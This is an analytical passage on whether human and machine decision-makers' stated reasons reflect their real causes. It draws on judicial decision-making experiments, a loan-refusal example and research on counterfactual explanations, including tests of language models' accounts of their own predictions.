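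In a further experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants rate the importance of the criteria before learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman. These participants judged male and female applicants about equally, while those who rated the criteria afterwards favoured the man. This is better evidence than the ratings alone because it suggests that being free to choose the criteria late helped to cause the discrimination, and did not only help to justify it. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the participants did not have to satisfy colleagues or run a police force.

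Someone who picked the educated man might say "I chose him because he was better educated", and this could be true, since his education may have decided the choice. But the person would be leaving out that education would have counted for less if the woman had been better educated. A forum that checked only whether education influenced the choice would miss the discrimination. To detect it, the forum would have to ask why education mattered so much in this case, or look at how the same person chose when the candidates' qualifications were reversed.

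### Reasons that become true later

Peters accepts much of this evidence but denies that people and machines are therefore equally opaque. He argues that someone who gives a reason often commits herself to acting on it, as well as describing her own mind. If a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, people will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she tends to act as her stated reason requires, so a statement that was inaccurate when she made it can become a good predictor of what she does next.

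The choice-blindness experiments offer some support. In follow-up studies, people who had explained why they chose a face they had not actually chosen tended to pick that face when the pair came up again. Strandberg and colleagues gave participants false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted it, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for the false answers.

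In the loan case, suppose a human officer has been deciding exactly as the lender's neural network does. She sincerely tells the applicant that she refuses people with a debt ratio above 38. On the assumptions used earlier, this statement fits 87 per cent of her decisions about people with an income of 40. If she now holds herself to it, it will fit all her later ones. The network would go on refusing people in the flagged area with a ratio of 35, whatever reason the lender gave in its letters. Peters points out that a tool that explains a black box has no influence over it, and that giving the tool control would defeat the purpose of using the more complex model. He worries that people will trust a machine's reasons because they wrongly assume that these are backed by something like the commitment a person makes when giving reasons.

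This difference is real, but it helps later applicants more than the one already refused. The officer's new consistency would not make her first letter true, and it could do harm if she had invented a poor reason and then felt bound to follow it. The experiments also show only that people stick to a face or an opinion, not that they go on to apply the particular reason they gave.

Peters also argues that stated reasons must be fairly reliable, since people seldom accuse one another of acting against them. Uhlmann and Cohen's results suggest that such accusations could instead be rare because inconsistency is hard to notice. A manager who hires an educated man one year and a streetwise one the next can cite the needs of the job both times. Each explanation will sound sensible, so nobody will accuse her of inconsistency unless they compare the two decisions.

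### Whether institutions make up for individuals

Maclure replied that courts and reviews make up for the gaps in people's reasoning. Peters thinks this concedes too much, because Maclure still seems to assume that a person without such support is as opaque as a machine.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the checks work so well. Rights of appeal are limited, and higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. They cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges much as it affected jurors. They also point out that people can accept a justification just because someone has offered one. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a stranger asked to jump the queue at a photocopier to copy five pages. About 60 per cent of people agreed when she gave no reason, and 93 per cent agreed when she gave the nearly empty reason "because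 I have to make copies".

The same study had a more encouraging result when the stranger wanted to copy 20 pages. The empty reason made no difference, and 24 per cent agreed with or without it. A real reason, that she was in a rush, raised this to 42 per cent. People apparently considered the reason more carefully when the favour was larger. A court or tribunal has even more cause to examine the reasons it is given, and the census case shows that judges can sometimes discover that an official's stated reason was contrived. But they needed thousands of pages of documents to do it, and few people who are refused a loan will have that many.

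Institutions can also check machines. A regulator could make the lender test its network with different postcodes and change the network if they affected its decisions. So Maclure's reply shows that human decisions are easier to trust where such checks exist, but not that people will always have this advantage over machines.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They argue that we are more responsible for how an algorithm decides than for how another person's brain does, because people design algorithms and can redesign them. We can also often find out more about an algorithm's design than about a brain's. They discuss the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed it down. Saying only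 that the system "believed" the nose was too high would leave out the flaw that most needed correcting, which was its reliance on a single sensor.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns networks whose internal features mean nothing to us. An image classifier might combine the colours of several pixels in a way that helps it recognise dogs but corresponds to no belief anyone could put into words. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations in terms of something like beliefs, but such an explanation may not exist for this kind of network. In that case, Günther and Kasirzadeh would explain the output by the network's design.

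The crash supports their view better than the classifier does, because engineers could read the aircraft's control program and find the fault. With a large neural network, they may know every detail of the design and still not know why it refused someone. The argument from responsibility still holds, because it does not depend on how easy the network is to understand. A lender chooses its model and can test it in ways that would be impossible or indecent with an employee. Unlike a scoring model, people also have some claim to privacy in their thoughts.

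### Trusting people's reasons less

One could also accept that people and machines are equally opaque and conclude that we should rely less on people's explanations, rather than more on machines'. If loan officers often misreport what influenced them, replacing the lender's network with a human officer would not be enough to protect the applicant. The officer might react to the address on the form without realising it, then find the debt ratio of 40 and sincerely cite it as the reason.

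The evidence suggests that people are reasonably good at reporting factors they knowingly weighed, but worse at reporting influences they failed to notice or would not think of as reasons. These influences include several that a forum most needs to hear about, such as a candidate's sex. It therefore makes sense to ask officials for their reasons, but not to treat their answers as proof of what caused the decision.

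Some precautions follow from the experiments. An employer can set its criteria and their weights before anyone opens an application. It can also have managers record their reasons when they make each decision, and then compare how they treated similar candidates. Ines could write down how many waiters she needs on a Saturday before she knows who will ask for the day off. She might still resent Paul, but she would be less likely to mistake that for concern about the rota.

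### Comparing people and machines directly

Zerilli conceded that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives, which makes it hard to apply his requirement that explanations of machines predict as well as human ones. But he saw no basis for thinking that a machine's reasons would be worse guides to what it does. Peters replied that he knew of no study comparing the two, and that intuition could support either side.

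An experiment could test stated reasons without directly examining how the decisions were made. Loan officers and a model would decide the same applications and give reasons for each decision. One group of observers would read the reasons and predict how the same officer or model decided other cases, while a second group would predict without reading them. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the reasons helped. Some of the cases should differ only in postcode, sex or another factor that nobody had mentioned, because otherwise an explanation could predict well and still conceal discrimination.

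The observers should also predict decisions made both before and after the officers gave their reasons. If the reasons improved predictions of the earlier decisions, that would show that the officers knew what had been moving them. If the reasons helped only with the later decisions, that would support Peters on commitment, but it would also mean that the officers had given the wrong explanation to applicants they had already refused.

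The study by Morris and colleagues provides some of the evidence about people, and in 2025 Dillon Plunkett, Morris and others applied a related method to language models. The people and the models did not decide the same cases, so the results cannot show which of them know their own reasons better. Neither study tested whether giving a reason changed later decisions.

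## Judicial opinions as a model for AI decisions

Judges explain their decisions in public, and more fully than most people who hold power over others. They may know no better than anyone else what led them to a decision, but courts rely on their written opinions every day. Babic and colleagues offer this practice as a model for AI decisions. Whether it is a good model depends on why an opinion is acceptable when nobody knows how the judge reached her result.

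### The hunch and the opinion

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in a law journal that he decided hard cases by "hunch". He studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a flash of intuition about which side was right. Then he looked for legal arguments to satisfy himself and his critics. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, went further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and work back to premises that support it, so an opinion reveals little about how the judge decided. Hutcheson and Frank were legal realists, who doubted that legal rules explain what courts do as fully as opinions suggest.

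Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the realists had confused how a judge reaches a result with whether her opinion supports it. He took the distinction from the philosophy of science. Hans Reichenbach had argued in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that psychologists should study the "context of discovery", in which a scientist thinks of a theory, and philosophers the "context of justification", in which she defends it. Wasserstrom imagines a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing possible formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a bowl. This is a poor way to look for a vaccine, but if trials showed that it worked, nobody would reject it because the formula came from a bowl. Similarly, starting from a hunch does not make a judge's decision wrong if she can go on to support the decision.

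On Wasserstrom's view, a judge must support a decision by showing that it follows from a legal rule and that the rule is a good one to have, given its effects. The lender's letter might pass both tests, because a ratio of 40 is over the limit of 38 and a limit on debt is a sensible rule for a lender.

However, trials would show whether the vaccine worked, while people test an opinion mainly by further argument. A good lawyer can often write a respectable opinion for either side, and in such cases the opinion does not explain why one side won. Frank also pointed out that a judge has to decide what happened before she can apply a rule to it. If she has a hunch that the defendant is lying, she can disbelieve him, and the rest of her opinion may follow from that finding without error.

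### What an appeal court reviews

A US federal appeals court normally decides questions of law for itself, but it accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. It is especially reluctant to overrule her about which witnesses to believe, which is the point that worried Frank.

Appeal judges also ignore the judge's motives. Even if they suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, they only look for legal errors and ask whether the reasons in her opinion are sound. Babic and colleagues also imagine a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the American Clean Water Act include wetlands. She may want to protect wetlands, but that does not make her reading of the phrase any more or less persuasive.

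Babic and colleagues admit that the comparison with AI decisions is imperfect. An appeal court reviews reasons that already exist, whereas Tom, the patient in the kidney queue, is asking for reasons that no one has given yet. This difference matters more than they suggest, because an appeal involves at least two people, one who commits herself to reasons and another who checks them. If a hospital employee writes the justification for a ranking that the model has already made, she is doing the trial judge's job, and someone else still has to check her reasons as an appeal court would.

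A court may also refuse to accept reasons that another person supplies later, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017). A Slovenian judge had convicted two people of theft and then retired without writing her reasons. Three years later, two judges who had not taken part in the trial wrote reasons for her verdicts. The court held that the defendants had not had a fair hearing, because the judges who wrote the reasons had not watched them give their side of the story, as the retired judge had. Babic and colleagues could reply that a model decides from a file, and the person who justifies its decision can read the same file. That is true of the lender's formula, but the person would still not know how the model had used the information in the file.

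### Commitment and candour

The reasons in an opinion can constrain a judge in later cases even if they did not produce her decision. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote him as saying that people who give a reason typically provide a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself". If a judge rules for a tenant because the landlord gave no written notice, her reason implies that any landlord who gives none should lose. Schauer thinks this commits her to ruling the same way in those cases, unless she can point to a relevant difference. It can therefore be sensible for a court to decide without giving reasons when nobody can foresee what they would commit it to.

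Suppose the lender's letters bound it as judicial opinions bind a court. If it refused one applicant because her ratio was above 38, it would have to refuse everyone else with a ratio above 38. The analyst tested that rule on 1,000 applicants and found 80 above the limit whom the network had approved. The lender would have to turn these 80 customers away or withdraw its reason. It would then have a strong incentive to give reasons that matched its practice, whereas at present it can cite the debt policy without consequence.

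David Shapiro's "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987) defends candour as a further restraint on judges, because constitutions, statutes and precedents can do little to limit judges who feel free to believe one thing about the law and write another. Shapiro asks only that judges not write what they do not believe. This rules out pretexts, but a judge who sincerely but wrongly thinks that a precedent decided the case for her is mistaken about her own reasons and has not broken the rule. Scott Altman's "Beyond Candor" (1990) even suggests that judges might obey the law better if they did not examine their motives too closely, because judges who believe that the law constrains them may try harder to follow it.

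### One appeal and two defendants

How far legal reasons constrain judges is partly an empirical question. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and to write brief reasons. The judges had to decide what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes, which the tribunal's statute prohibits but does not define. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others one that weakly favoured the defendant. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful, nationalist Serb, a difference that had no legal bearing on his guilt.

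Judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

If these judges were typical, at least 45 in every 100 would have reached the opposite result with the other defendant, and nobody could tell from the opinions which ones. An appeal court would have had trouble finding an error in either result. In the real case, the tribunal's own appeal judges had reversed the conviction, and another panel of the same court later rejected their reasoning at length.

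Judges routinely say that sympathy plays no part in their decisions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The judges in the experiment may have believed this of their own decisions, because each saw only one defendant and could not compare him with the other. The two defendants also differed in ethnicity as well as attitude, so it is unclear what influenced the judges.

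The size of the effect is also uncertain. Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) combined the American results with those of judges from six other countries and found a much smaller gap. Among all 299 judges, the two defendants' rates differed by nine points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). If the gap was about 45 points among the 29 Americans included, it averaged only about 5 points among the other judges.

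The precedents had no clear effect on the verdicts either. Judges who received the strongest precedent for reversing the conviction upheld it only six percentage points less often than those whose precedent supported it. Even among judges who cited the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points. Both differences may have been due to chance. All the Indian judges who received the strongest precedent for reversal upheld the conviction. When the judges then chose a prison sentence, they tended to choose a longer one if the instructions had used a longer sentence as an example.

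These results weaken Schauer's argument, because a stated reason does not restrain a court much if later judges can cite it and still decide as they would have anyway. But Spamann and colleagues point out that precedents clearly matter in some cases. Every American court has followed the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. Lower courts know that a higher court will reverse them if they ignore a clear precedent. They have more freedom in a new kind of case that no earlier decision quite fits.

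A better-known study is weaker evidence about judges. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners succeeded about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate recovered after a food break. Babic and colleagues cite the study to show that an opinion may not reveal a judge's real reasons. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner added in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the pattern. Spamann and Klöhn avoided this problem by assigning defendants to judges at random.

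### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. Law students had behaved in the same way in an earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. (Another language model, Claude, drafted the summary, and Posner and Saran edited it.)

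The pattern has held in later experiments with models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a dispute over which state's law should apply. Human judges disagreed with one another and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. "Error" here means a departure from the law, but some legal rules are flexible enough that a judge who departs from the expected answer may just be using her discretion.

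On the two factors that Posner and Saran varied, GPT-4o's reasons described its decisions more accurately than the judges' reasons described theirs. When GPT-4o's reasons described the defendant's character as irrelevant, it made no difference to the result. The judges didn't mention his character in their reasons, although it apparently made a large difference to their decisions. One possible explanation comes from Posner, who says that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind them. A model might therefore learn to decide as judges say they do.

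A model's answer may also depend on other things it would not cite as reasons. Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings, and its answers varied with the wording. No judicial opinion would cite the phrasing of a prompt as a ground for its result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. It finds that the experiments that seem to support such use are fragile, and it does not accept that a persuasive answer shows that the method behind it is sound.

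Consistency is also limited evidence of good judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every language model tested chose criminal sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. Such consistency would reduce the role of luck in sentencing, but if most of the judges were too harsh on some kinds of defendant, a model that stayed close to their average would be too harsh as well.

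Posner and Saran do not think the model's strictness makes it a better judge. They suggest that experienced judges depart from the rules when following them would be unjust, and that law students have yet to learn this. They may be right, but then the judges' opinions are open to Shapiro's objection. If sympathy for a defendant is a good ground for reversing his conviction, judges should say so and let others dispute it; otherwise, it should not move them. Either way, their silence does not help anyone hold them to account.

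### What courts have and lenders lack

A legal opinion binds the parties even if it began as a hunch, because courts have other safeguards, including argument between opponents. Before the judge decides, each side has attacked the other's evidence, and the judge has to address the strongest points. This does not make judges neutral. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* describes polarised reasoning between Democratic and Republican judges on American appeal courts, although these courts assign cases at random and lawyers for both sides supply the arguments. But a losing party has still had a chance to expose a bad reason before it counted against her. GPT-4o had this benefit too, because both sides had already argued the appeal it was given. By contrast, nobody argued the loan applicant's side before the lender refused her, and she could not have objected to the use of her postcode because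 she did not know about it.

Precedent depends on publication. A litigant can quote a court's earlier opinions back to it, but a loan applicant cannot quote letters that the lender sent privately to others, so the lender is free to give each applicant a different principle. The lender could instead publish its reasons without names and let applicants rely on them. An applicant from the flagged area with a debt ratio of 35 could then point out that the debt limit did not explain his refusal and ask what did.

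Courts also try to keep judges with suspect motives from deciding cases. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the head of a coal company had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict there. The judge refused to step aside and voted with a 3–2 majority for the company. The U.S. Supreme Court set the decision aside because the risk of bias was too high, without finding that he was actually biased or that the majority's legal reasoning was wrong. The bribed judge, whom Babic and colleagues treat as an extreme exception, is therefore part of a larger group of cases in which courts consider a judge's possible motives. Courts can ignore motives on most appeals partly because other rules have already dealt with the most worrying ones.

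The nearest equivalent to recusal for a model would be to keep the postcode out of its inputs, or to reject a model whose supplier earns more from refusals. Neither works quite like recusal, because the judge who takes over probably has different prejudices, whereas lenders that buy the same model share its faults. An applicant could go from one lender to the next and get essentially the same decision each time.

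The last safeguard is an appeal to someone independent who can change the result. If staff at a lender's complaints desk reviewed only the letter, they would compare 40 with 38 and uphold the refusal. To do better, they would need access to the model and the authority to overrule it.

A judge who uses a language model for help with an opinion keeps most of these safeguards. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which the model helps to produce the opinion but the judge keeps final control and responsibility. Appeal judges may still care how she used it. A trial judge told the Wall Street Journal that AI had helped him with parts of an election case in Texas. *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that an appeal court reviewing one of his election cases commented on the interview,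 although it was unclear whether he had been talking about that case. The appeal judges repeated a senator's warning that AI must not replace legal judgement. Another federal judge volunteered in an opinion that he had asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", even though the answer did not affect the outcome.

Posner doubts that AI will displace judges, but his lecture mentioned AI arbitration platforms, including one that the American Arbitration Association has developed. AI could therefore be adopted in private arbitration before it is adopted in the courts. Parties to arbitration give up much of what makes a legal opinion trustworthy. Awards are usually private and do not bind later arbitrators. American courts seldom correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law, though they can set an award aside for corruption or evident partiality. This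 is almost the reverse of an ordinary appeal, because the court examines what may have influenced the arbitrator and mostly does not review the reasoning. It makes sense to ask more about the origin of a decision when nobody will review the reasons for it. Most AI decisions about loans or jobs are closer to arbitration than to a trial in this respect, although the applicants, unlike parties to arbitration, have not agreed to give up these protections.

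Where these safeguards are missing, the lender could build them or check directly what caused each decision. Checking causes is much easier with a model than with a judge. Spamann and Klöhn showed that the defendant's character swayed their judges as a group, but they could not retest each judge on the same case with the other defendant, because she would remember the first version. Posner and Saran could run this test on GPT-4o as often as they liked. An appeal court has no such test, so it has to accept a judge's account of her own decision. A person reviewing the applicant's refusal could change the postcode and, if the refusal became an approval, send the case back, however well the letter justified the refusal.

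## How much an account may leave out

Changing the postcode is only one of three ways to turn the applicant's refusal into an approval. With her other entries unchanged, either a debt ratio of 30 or an income of 55 would also have raised her score to exactly 550 and got her the loan. If the lender mentions only the debt ratio, it tells her nothing false, but she never learns about the postcode. Still, every account has to leave something out. The refusal also depended on the pass mark, on her having applied at all, and on whoever wrote the formula, and a letter that listed everything would be useless to her. The question is which omissions are acceptable.

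### Why this and not that

One way to shorten the list is to work out exactly what she asked. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that when we ask why something happened, we are asking why it happened instead of certain alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, or why he chose an apple and not a pear, and only the context shows which. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton making the same point, that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than".

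David Lewis held in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Asking why the event happened rather than a particular alternative helps to select that information, because the answer should cite a cause that would have played no part in the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Peter Lipton objected in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) that this test accepts too many causes. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, but it would not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. Lipton therefore required a difference between the two cases, a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it did not happen.

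His condition gives definite answers about the loan:

| "Why did you refuse me, when you approved ..." | Answer |
|---|---|
| "my neighbour outside the flagged area, who has the same income and debt ratio?" | Postcode |
| "my sister, who lives with me and has the same income but a ratio of 30?" | Debt |
| "my lodger, who has the same ratio but an income of 55?" | Income |

The lender could not answer the first question by citing the applicant's debts, because her neighbour owes just as much. But if she asks only "Why did you refuse me?", the obvious contrast is with being approved, and any of the three factors could be the answer. The lender then chooses the contrast for her, usually without telling her.

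### What people select

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had found about everyday explanations, for people who design explanations of AI. He reported that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes rather than the whole history. They favour abnormal causes, so they explain a fire by the dropped cigarette and don't mention the oxygen. They also fit their answers to what the listener already believes.

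These habits make explanations short, but they do not settle what the lender should say, because what counts as abnormal depends on what someone is used to. A clerk who sees 40 points come off every application from the flagged area may start to treat the deduction as background, like the oxygen, and look for something unusual in the file. To the applicant, the deduction would be the most surprising thing about the refusal. An answer fitted to her would mention the postcode, since she already knows about her debts but not that her postcode counted against her.

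People's preferences are also a doubtful guide. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle had done in short driving scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters thought explanations that cited a purpose were better than ones that described how things could have gone differently. (In earlier studies of much simpler systems, people had found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than plain causal ones.)

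Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual can change either the cause or the decision. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the decision to show why stopping was a good idea. The lender could use the second form and write, "If we had lent to you, you would probably have fallen behind." This might be true, and the applicant might find it more satisfying than a list of factors, but it offers a justification and leaves out everything that lowered her score.

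### The nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Many different changes may reverse a decision, and they suggest reporting the smallest. For an application x, the method looks for an altered copy x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

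Here f is the model's score and y′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 550. The method raises λ step by step, so that missing the target costs more and more, until the altered copy scores close enough to it. The distance d measures how much the copy differs from the real application:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, is how far a typical applicant is from the median on that input. Dividing a change by MADₖ makes it count as small when applicants often differ by that much. Measuring changes this way also tends to produce explanations that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to follow.

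Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by 10 and debt ratios by 5. Raising the applicant's income by 15 is then a change of 15 / 10 = 1.5, and lowering her debt ratio by 10 is a change of 10 / 5 = 2, so the letter would mention income. If the lender's other customers had more varied debt ratios, with a typical difference of 8, the change in her ratio would measure only 1.25, and the letter would mention debt instead, even though neither she nor the formula had changed.

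Four applicants in five have an unflagged postcode, so the median applicant is unflagged and the median deviation is zero. Because the measure divides by that deviation, it can't be used for postcodes, and somebody has to decide how large a step a change of postcode is. The letter will name the postcode if they count the change as 1, but never if they count it as 3 or rule it out because people can't easily move house.

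Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam results and race. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average predicted grade. For one student with earlier grades of 2.7, using a simple distance measure meant raising those grades to an impossible 8.4. Using the measure above left them unchanged and raised the exam result from 18.3 to 34.9.

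It also gave different students different kinds of explanation. The nearest change included being white for the two Black students in the example, but never included race for the three white students, although the same network had assessed them all. Wachter and colleagues warn that a protected characteristic's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that it was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, and they think large-scale statistics uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

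*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, an explanation that covers all the nearest cases with a different outcome instead of just one. If altering any one entry counted as one step, the applicant's three changes would be equally small, and the lender would have to report all of them. The lender would still have to justify counting changes this way.

### Choices that the applicant cannot see

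Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such explanations look automatic but depend on the decision-maker's hidden choices. One assumption is that a person can change one input without changing the others. In their example, someone who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, so she may still be denied the loan.

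The loan formula can mislead in a similar way. The applicant pays 16,000 a year on her debts. The statement about an income of 55,000 assumes that her ratio of debt payments to income stays at 40 per cent, so that her payments rise to 22,000. If her payments stayed the same, a higher income would lower her ratio, and she would qualify at about 46,600. The statement is true of the formula, but if she took it as advice, she would aim for a rise in income more than twice as large as she needs.

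Barocas and colleagues add that a lender cannot tell from its data how hard a change would be for an applicant. One lender's figures might equate an extra year in a job with 5,000 dollars of income, and a competitor's with 10,000. An applicant may also have reasons to keep or change jobs that no lender knows about, such as better health insurance. And a lender that could have offered her a loan at several interest rates might tell her what she needs to qualify for the rate that earns it the most.

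The most serious danger is leaving out factors that people cannot change. Counterfactual explanations are usually meant as advice, so their designers prefer factors that are easy to alter. Barocas and colleagues point out that this preference could hide that a decision depended largely on race. If an applicant wants to know what counted against her, the factors that are hardest to change may be the ones to report. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) makes a related criticism, that researchers sometimes confuse what in the input caused an output with what a person can do about it. Telling an applicant who cannot move to lower her debt ratio to 30 is good advice but a poor explanation of why the lender refused her.

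Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision makers at least to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a duty to act in the person's interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Giving everyone more counterfactuals would help too, but enough of them could reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret. Even from her three counterfactuals, the applicant could infer that ten points of debt ratio count as much as 15,000 of income.

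### Deeper explanations

A single counterfactual also leaves out the pattern behind it. Buijsman argues that "you would have got the loan with a ratio of 30" explains the refusal only because the applicant guesses a rule from it, and she may guess wrong. She would probably conclude that the lender's limit is 30 for everyone with her income, but the limit is 43 outside the flagged area.

Buijsman, adapting the work of the philosopher James Woodward, holds that an explanation needs a generalisation that covers both the actual case and at least one case with a different result. An explanation is deeper when it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, "At your income, we accept ratios up to 30 in your area and up to 43 elsewhere" is much deeper than the single counterfactual and only a little longer, and it has to mention the area.

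More general terms do not always make an account deeper. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" explains this better than "because the card was scarlet". But "because the card was stimulating", where "stimulating" covers food and tickling as well as red things, explains less, because it brings in things that had nothing to do with this case. A letter that gave "risk factors in your application" as the reason for a decision would be too general in the same way.

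There is some evidence that rules help more than examples. In an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) on a system that advised on insulin doses, people who saw a rule were better at identifying the decisive factor than people who saw no explanation, while people who saw example cases were not. The rules did not help people predict the system's next decision, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision.

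Depth alone still does not determine what the lender may omit. Buijsman treats accuracy across many cases as a merit in an explanation, but a rule can be accurate for most applicants and inaccurate for the minority in the flagged area. A deep explanation of how the formula treats debt and income might also satisfy an economist but omit the one thing the applicant would complain about.

### Incomplete and unfaithful accounts

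An account is *incomplete* if it is true but omits something that contributed to the decision, as in "You would have got the loan with a ratio of 30." It is *unfaithful* if it cites something that did not contribute, or misstates how something contributed. "We refused you because your ratio was above 38" is unfaithful because the formula had no such limit.

The distinction is weaker than it looks, because people draw conclusions from what an account leaves out. If the lender writes "The reason for our decision was your level of debt", the word "the" implies that nothing else made the difference. The applicant would reasonably conclude that her neighbour with the same debts was also refused. An omission is therefore harmless only if it does not lead her to believe something false about how the lender decides. The lender can check this by showing people draft letters, asking them how it would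 treat various other applicants, and comparing their answers with the model's decisions on those applications.

Another test is who picks the contrast. The lender should let the applicant name the case she wants to compare with hers, and then explain the difference. But she would not think to ask about a neighbour across the boundary if she did not know the boundary existed, so the lender could first list the inputs it used.

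The lender should also ask whether an omitted factor would change the applicant's judgement of the refusal, or what she did next. Paul may be slightly more forgiving if he hears that Ines had slept badly, but hearing about the grudge would completely change what he thinks of her refusal. By this test the lender can leave out the size of the constant in its formula but not the postcode, because a different postcode would have reversed the result by itself and many people would think it unfair to count postcodes. The test is hard to apply to a network with thousands of inputs, and people's sense of what is fair can mislead them. Wachter and colleagues cite research in which algorithms became slightly more racist when they were restricted mainly to inputs that people thought fair.

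Finally, the lender should decide how it will choose which reasons to give before it sees the case, and use the same method for everybody. A regulator could then compare the letters with the model. If a different postcode would have reversed hundreds of refusals and no letter mentioned postcode, the method would be at fault even though every letter was true.

### Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

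A lender that used a language model could ask it for a counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers from seven models. In one task, each model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then described how the person would have to differ for the opposite prediction. Mayne and colleagues gave the altered case to the same model in a new conversation. They had already recorded the model's prediction for every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction.

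When asked for any change that would work, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. In a task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often raised a prediction above $1.5 million by choosing the biggest house the task allowed, with the most rooms and floors. This is like telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with a huge salary and no debts, which is true but no use to her. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little, and on the income task the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. An answer that changes too little is like telling the applicant that lowering her ratio to 38 would have got her the loan, which is false. Among these seven models, the more capable ones did not do clearly better, though newer models may.

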